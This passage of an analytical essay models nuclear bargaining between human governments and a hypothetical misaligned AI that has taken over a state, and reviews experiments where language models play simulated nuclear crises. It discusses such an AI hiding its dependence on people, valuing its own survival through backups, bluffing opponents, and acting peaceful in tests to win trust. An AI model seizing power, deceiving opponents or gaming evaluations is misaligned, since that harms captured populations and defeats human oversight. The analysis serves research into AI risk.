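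Fear of losing everything could also restrain the AI. If it valued its future at 1,000 units and saw a 5 per cent chance that nuclear war would destroy it, its expected loss from such a war would rise from 12 to 62. It would then accept less than a 5 per cent risk of war for the concession worth 3. Even a small chance of destruction could therefore matter more to the AI than losing all its cities, although reliable backups would reduce that chance.

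Outside governments would not know any of these values. An AI that still needed human workers would have good reason to hide that need, since appearing indifferent to their deaths would make it seem less likely to back down. Human leaders have to work at seeming reckless, a tactic known as the madman strategy, but an AI-run state might get that reputation as soon as other countries learned that an AI was in charge.

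### Threats to retaliate and threats to strike first

Outside states' threats to retaliate would be much more credible than threats to strike first. Retaliation would not bring back the dead, but anger and orders given in advance still make the threat credible.

Now suppose that the AI-run state is taking over a smaller country, and that an outside government whose cities are intact values that country's independence at 5 units. The government would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, so the AI would have little reason to believe a threat to start one. But the government could credibly run a risk of nearly 5 per cent, for instance by sending troops to the country under attack. An AI that would lose only 12 units in the war would run the same risk for a gain of just 0.6. So the government would probably win only if the AI placed little value on the country.

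Promises to defend allies have the same weakness. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Such promises still seem to have some effect. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that countries that have a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state are less often the targets of violent disputes. But the attackers in those cases were human governments, which had their own cities to protect.

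Outside states might defend each other more firmly if each expected to be the next target. Even so, each would prefer that another take the risk. If France stood up to the AI over Canada, India would share the benefit without endangering Delhi.

### A captured population and a hidden ruler

The AI could remind foreign voters that its people had never chosen its rule, but that might not stop a human government from retaliating. Western countries aimed missiles at the Soviet Union for decades, although its citizens had little say in its policy. But Western leaders believed that the threat to those citizens influenced Moscow. If everyone knew that the AI did not care about its people, killing them would achieve nothing except revenge, so the threat would be less credible. Outside states would also have a practical reason to spare them, since the AI's own engineers and officers might help to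 remove it.

Outside states might not know that an AI was in control. Suppose a government thinks it faces an ordinary president in a dispute worth 1 unit to each side. It expects the president to give way once the risk of war passes about 1 per cent. But if an AI that barely values people is making the decisions, its opponent will hold out until the risk reaches nearly 8 per cent. The government might keep raising the risk, believing that its opponent was about to give in.

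Intelligence might not settle whether an AI controls a rival state. If analysts start with a 10 per cent belief that it does, then observe behaviour that is five times as likely under AI control as under human control, they should raise their estimate to about 36 per cent. That is too high to ignore but a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. Ordinary politicians could exploit the doubt. A president might hint that an AI was in command to look more resolved, or accuse a rival of being under AI control to justify an attack.

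### The pressure to strike early

An outside government could decide to fight while its arsenal still worked, because once the AI could disarm its rivals, they would have no way to punish it for breaking a promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which also makes a treaty with the AI-run state hard to trust.

Other nuclear states could feel pressure to strike first if they expected the AI to become able to disarm them, even before it could. Secrecy would add to this pressure, because a government that couldn't tell how far the AI's research had advanced might assume the worst. Horowitz warns that AI-based tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could push nuclear powers to strike first in a crisis if they lost confidence in their ability to retaliate.

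Suppose a war started now would cost an outside state *W*. Let *x* be the chance that the AI will otherwise disarm and dominate it, *D* the harm that this would do, and *s* the chance that an early strike would prevent it. The early strike is worthwhile if

*s* × *x* × *D* > *W*.

If domination by the AI would be no worse than nuclear war, an early nuclear strike would never be worthwhile. If domination would be three times as bad, because the AI might kill everyone, and a strike had an even chance of preventing it, a threatened government would need to be more than 67 per cent sure that domination was coming. If the government could limit its own losses to 40 per cent of those in a full nuclear war, it would need to be only 27 per cent sure. Threatened governments would therefore probably consider sabotage or conventional attacks on the AI's satellites before a nuclear strike, though the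 AI might not keep the war limited.

The chance of success is the weakest part of the case for an early strike, because destroying the large data centres would leave copies of the AI elsewhere and the AI's submarines could still fire back. Waiting until the AI had dispersed its computers would lower the chance further.

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and decided not to. China could not have hit the United States in reply, so the decision suggests that governments need more than an alarming forecast to start a war. But the officials could expect to deter China once it had the bomb, and governments facing a misaligned AI might not be able to expect the same.

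### Threats backed by a machine

A state can also gain an advantage in a crisis by committing itself not to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win. Schwartz and Horowitz designed their experiments to test whether handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine has a similar effect.

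In a scenario of a Russian invasion of Estonia, Russia first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. It then explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them, with either President Putin or an AI system controlling the launch.

The first experiment, in 2023, had 800 British participants. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. The explicit threats raised that to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. When the launch was automatic, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than when Putin kept control, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent when he kept control.

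A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used a less absolute description of the automatic system. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically clear effect on whether people would defy the threat.

The third experiment tested 117 members of parliament. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 per cent if it was automatic, a negligible difference. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the launch was automatic, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person.

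Every threat from an AI-run state would come from a machine, so if foreign politicians reacted like the members of parliament, they might be a little more willing to give way once they knew about the takeover. But the AI in the experiment was a tripwire set up by a human leader. An AI that ran a state could still decide not to carry out a threat, so it might have to build its own tripwire to get the same advantage.

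### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. The models could sign trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

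Payne's simulated crises were longer and closer to brinkmanship. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

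Threats mostly failed to make the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, which included alerts and warnings as well as attacks, and after 18 per cent of those at least as severe as using battlefield nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The models often used battlefield nuclear weapons, but all-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option and an accident escalated the conflict to all-out war. Schelling's climbers face the same danger, since they can go over the edge while trying to stop just short of it.

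The models also misjudged each other's resolve. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. An AI-run state could make the same mistake about a human government that had given way several times and then decided it could not do so again.

Bluffing helped Claude more than it helped Gemini. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. It won 8 of its 12 games against other models. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and won only 4, so unpredictability alone was not enough.

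Other simulations have been calmer. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson given the earlier work of Rivera's group and Payne.

Humans don't always do better in such games. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recounts. In more recent wargames with military officers, officials and academics, some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

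### What role-play can show

The rules of Payne's game explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a model could win with a move that would probably have destroyed its country in real life. In terms of the crisis model, the players had almost nothing to lose by escalating.

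The instructions also mattered, since they described one side's leader as cunning, unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. In games between a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before their chance disappeared, but the rising power had been told that the opportunity might not come again. The games are therefore weak evidence that an AI would see the same need to strike early without such a prompt.

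Jensen and colleagues found that models' advice depends heavily on which country they are advising. In otherwise identical situations, the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option clearly raised the rate in only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have been partly imitating the countries they were advising, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want for themselves.

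These experiments do show that existing models can practise brinkmanship, including by misleading an opponent and using its expectations against it. A more capable AI would presumably have these skills too.

The experiments can't show what a misaligned AI would do with real computers and a real future at stake. It might be far more careful than a model that can lose only a game. It might also behave peacefully in a test to gain people's trust, so peaceful results would not be reassuring either. A better experiment would stop rewarding the side that escalates further and would let the models keep resources from one game to the next, so that they would lose resources they could have used later if they fought a nuclear war.
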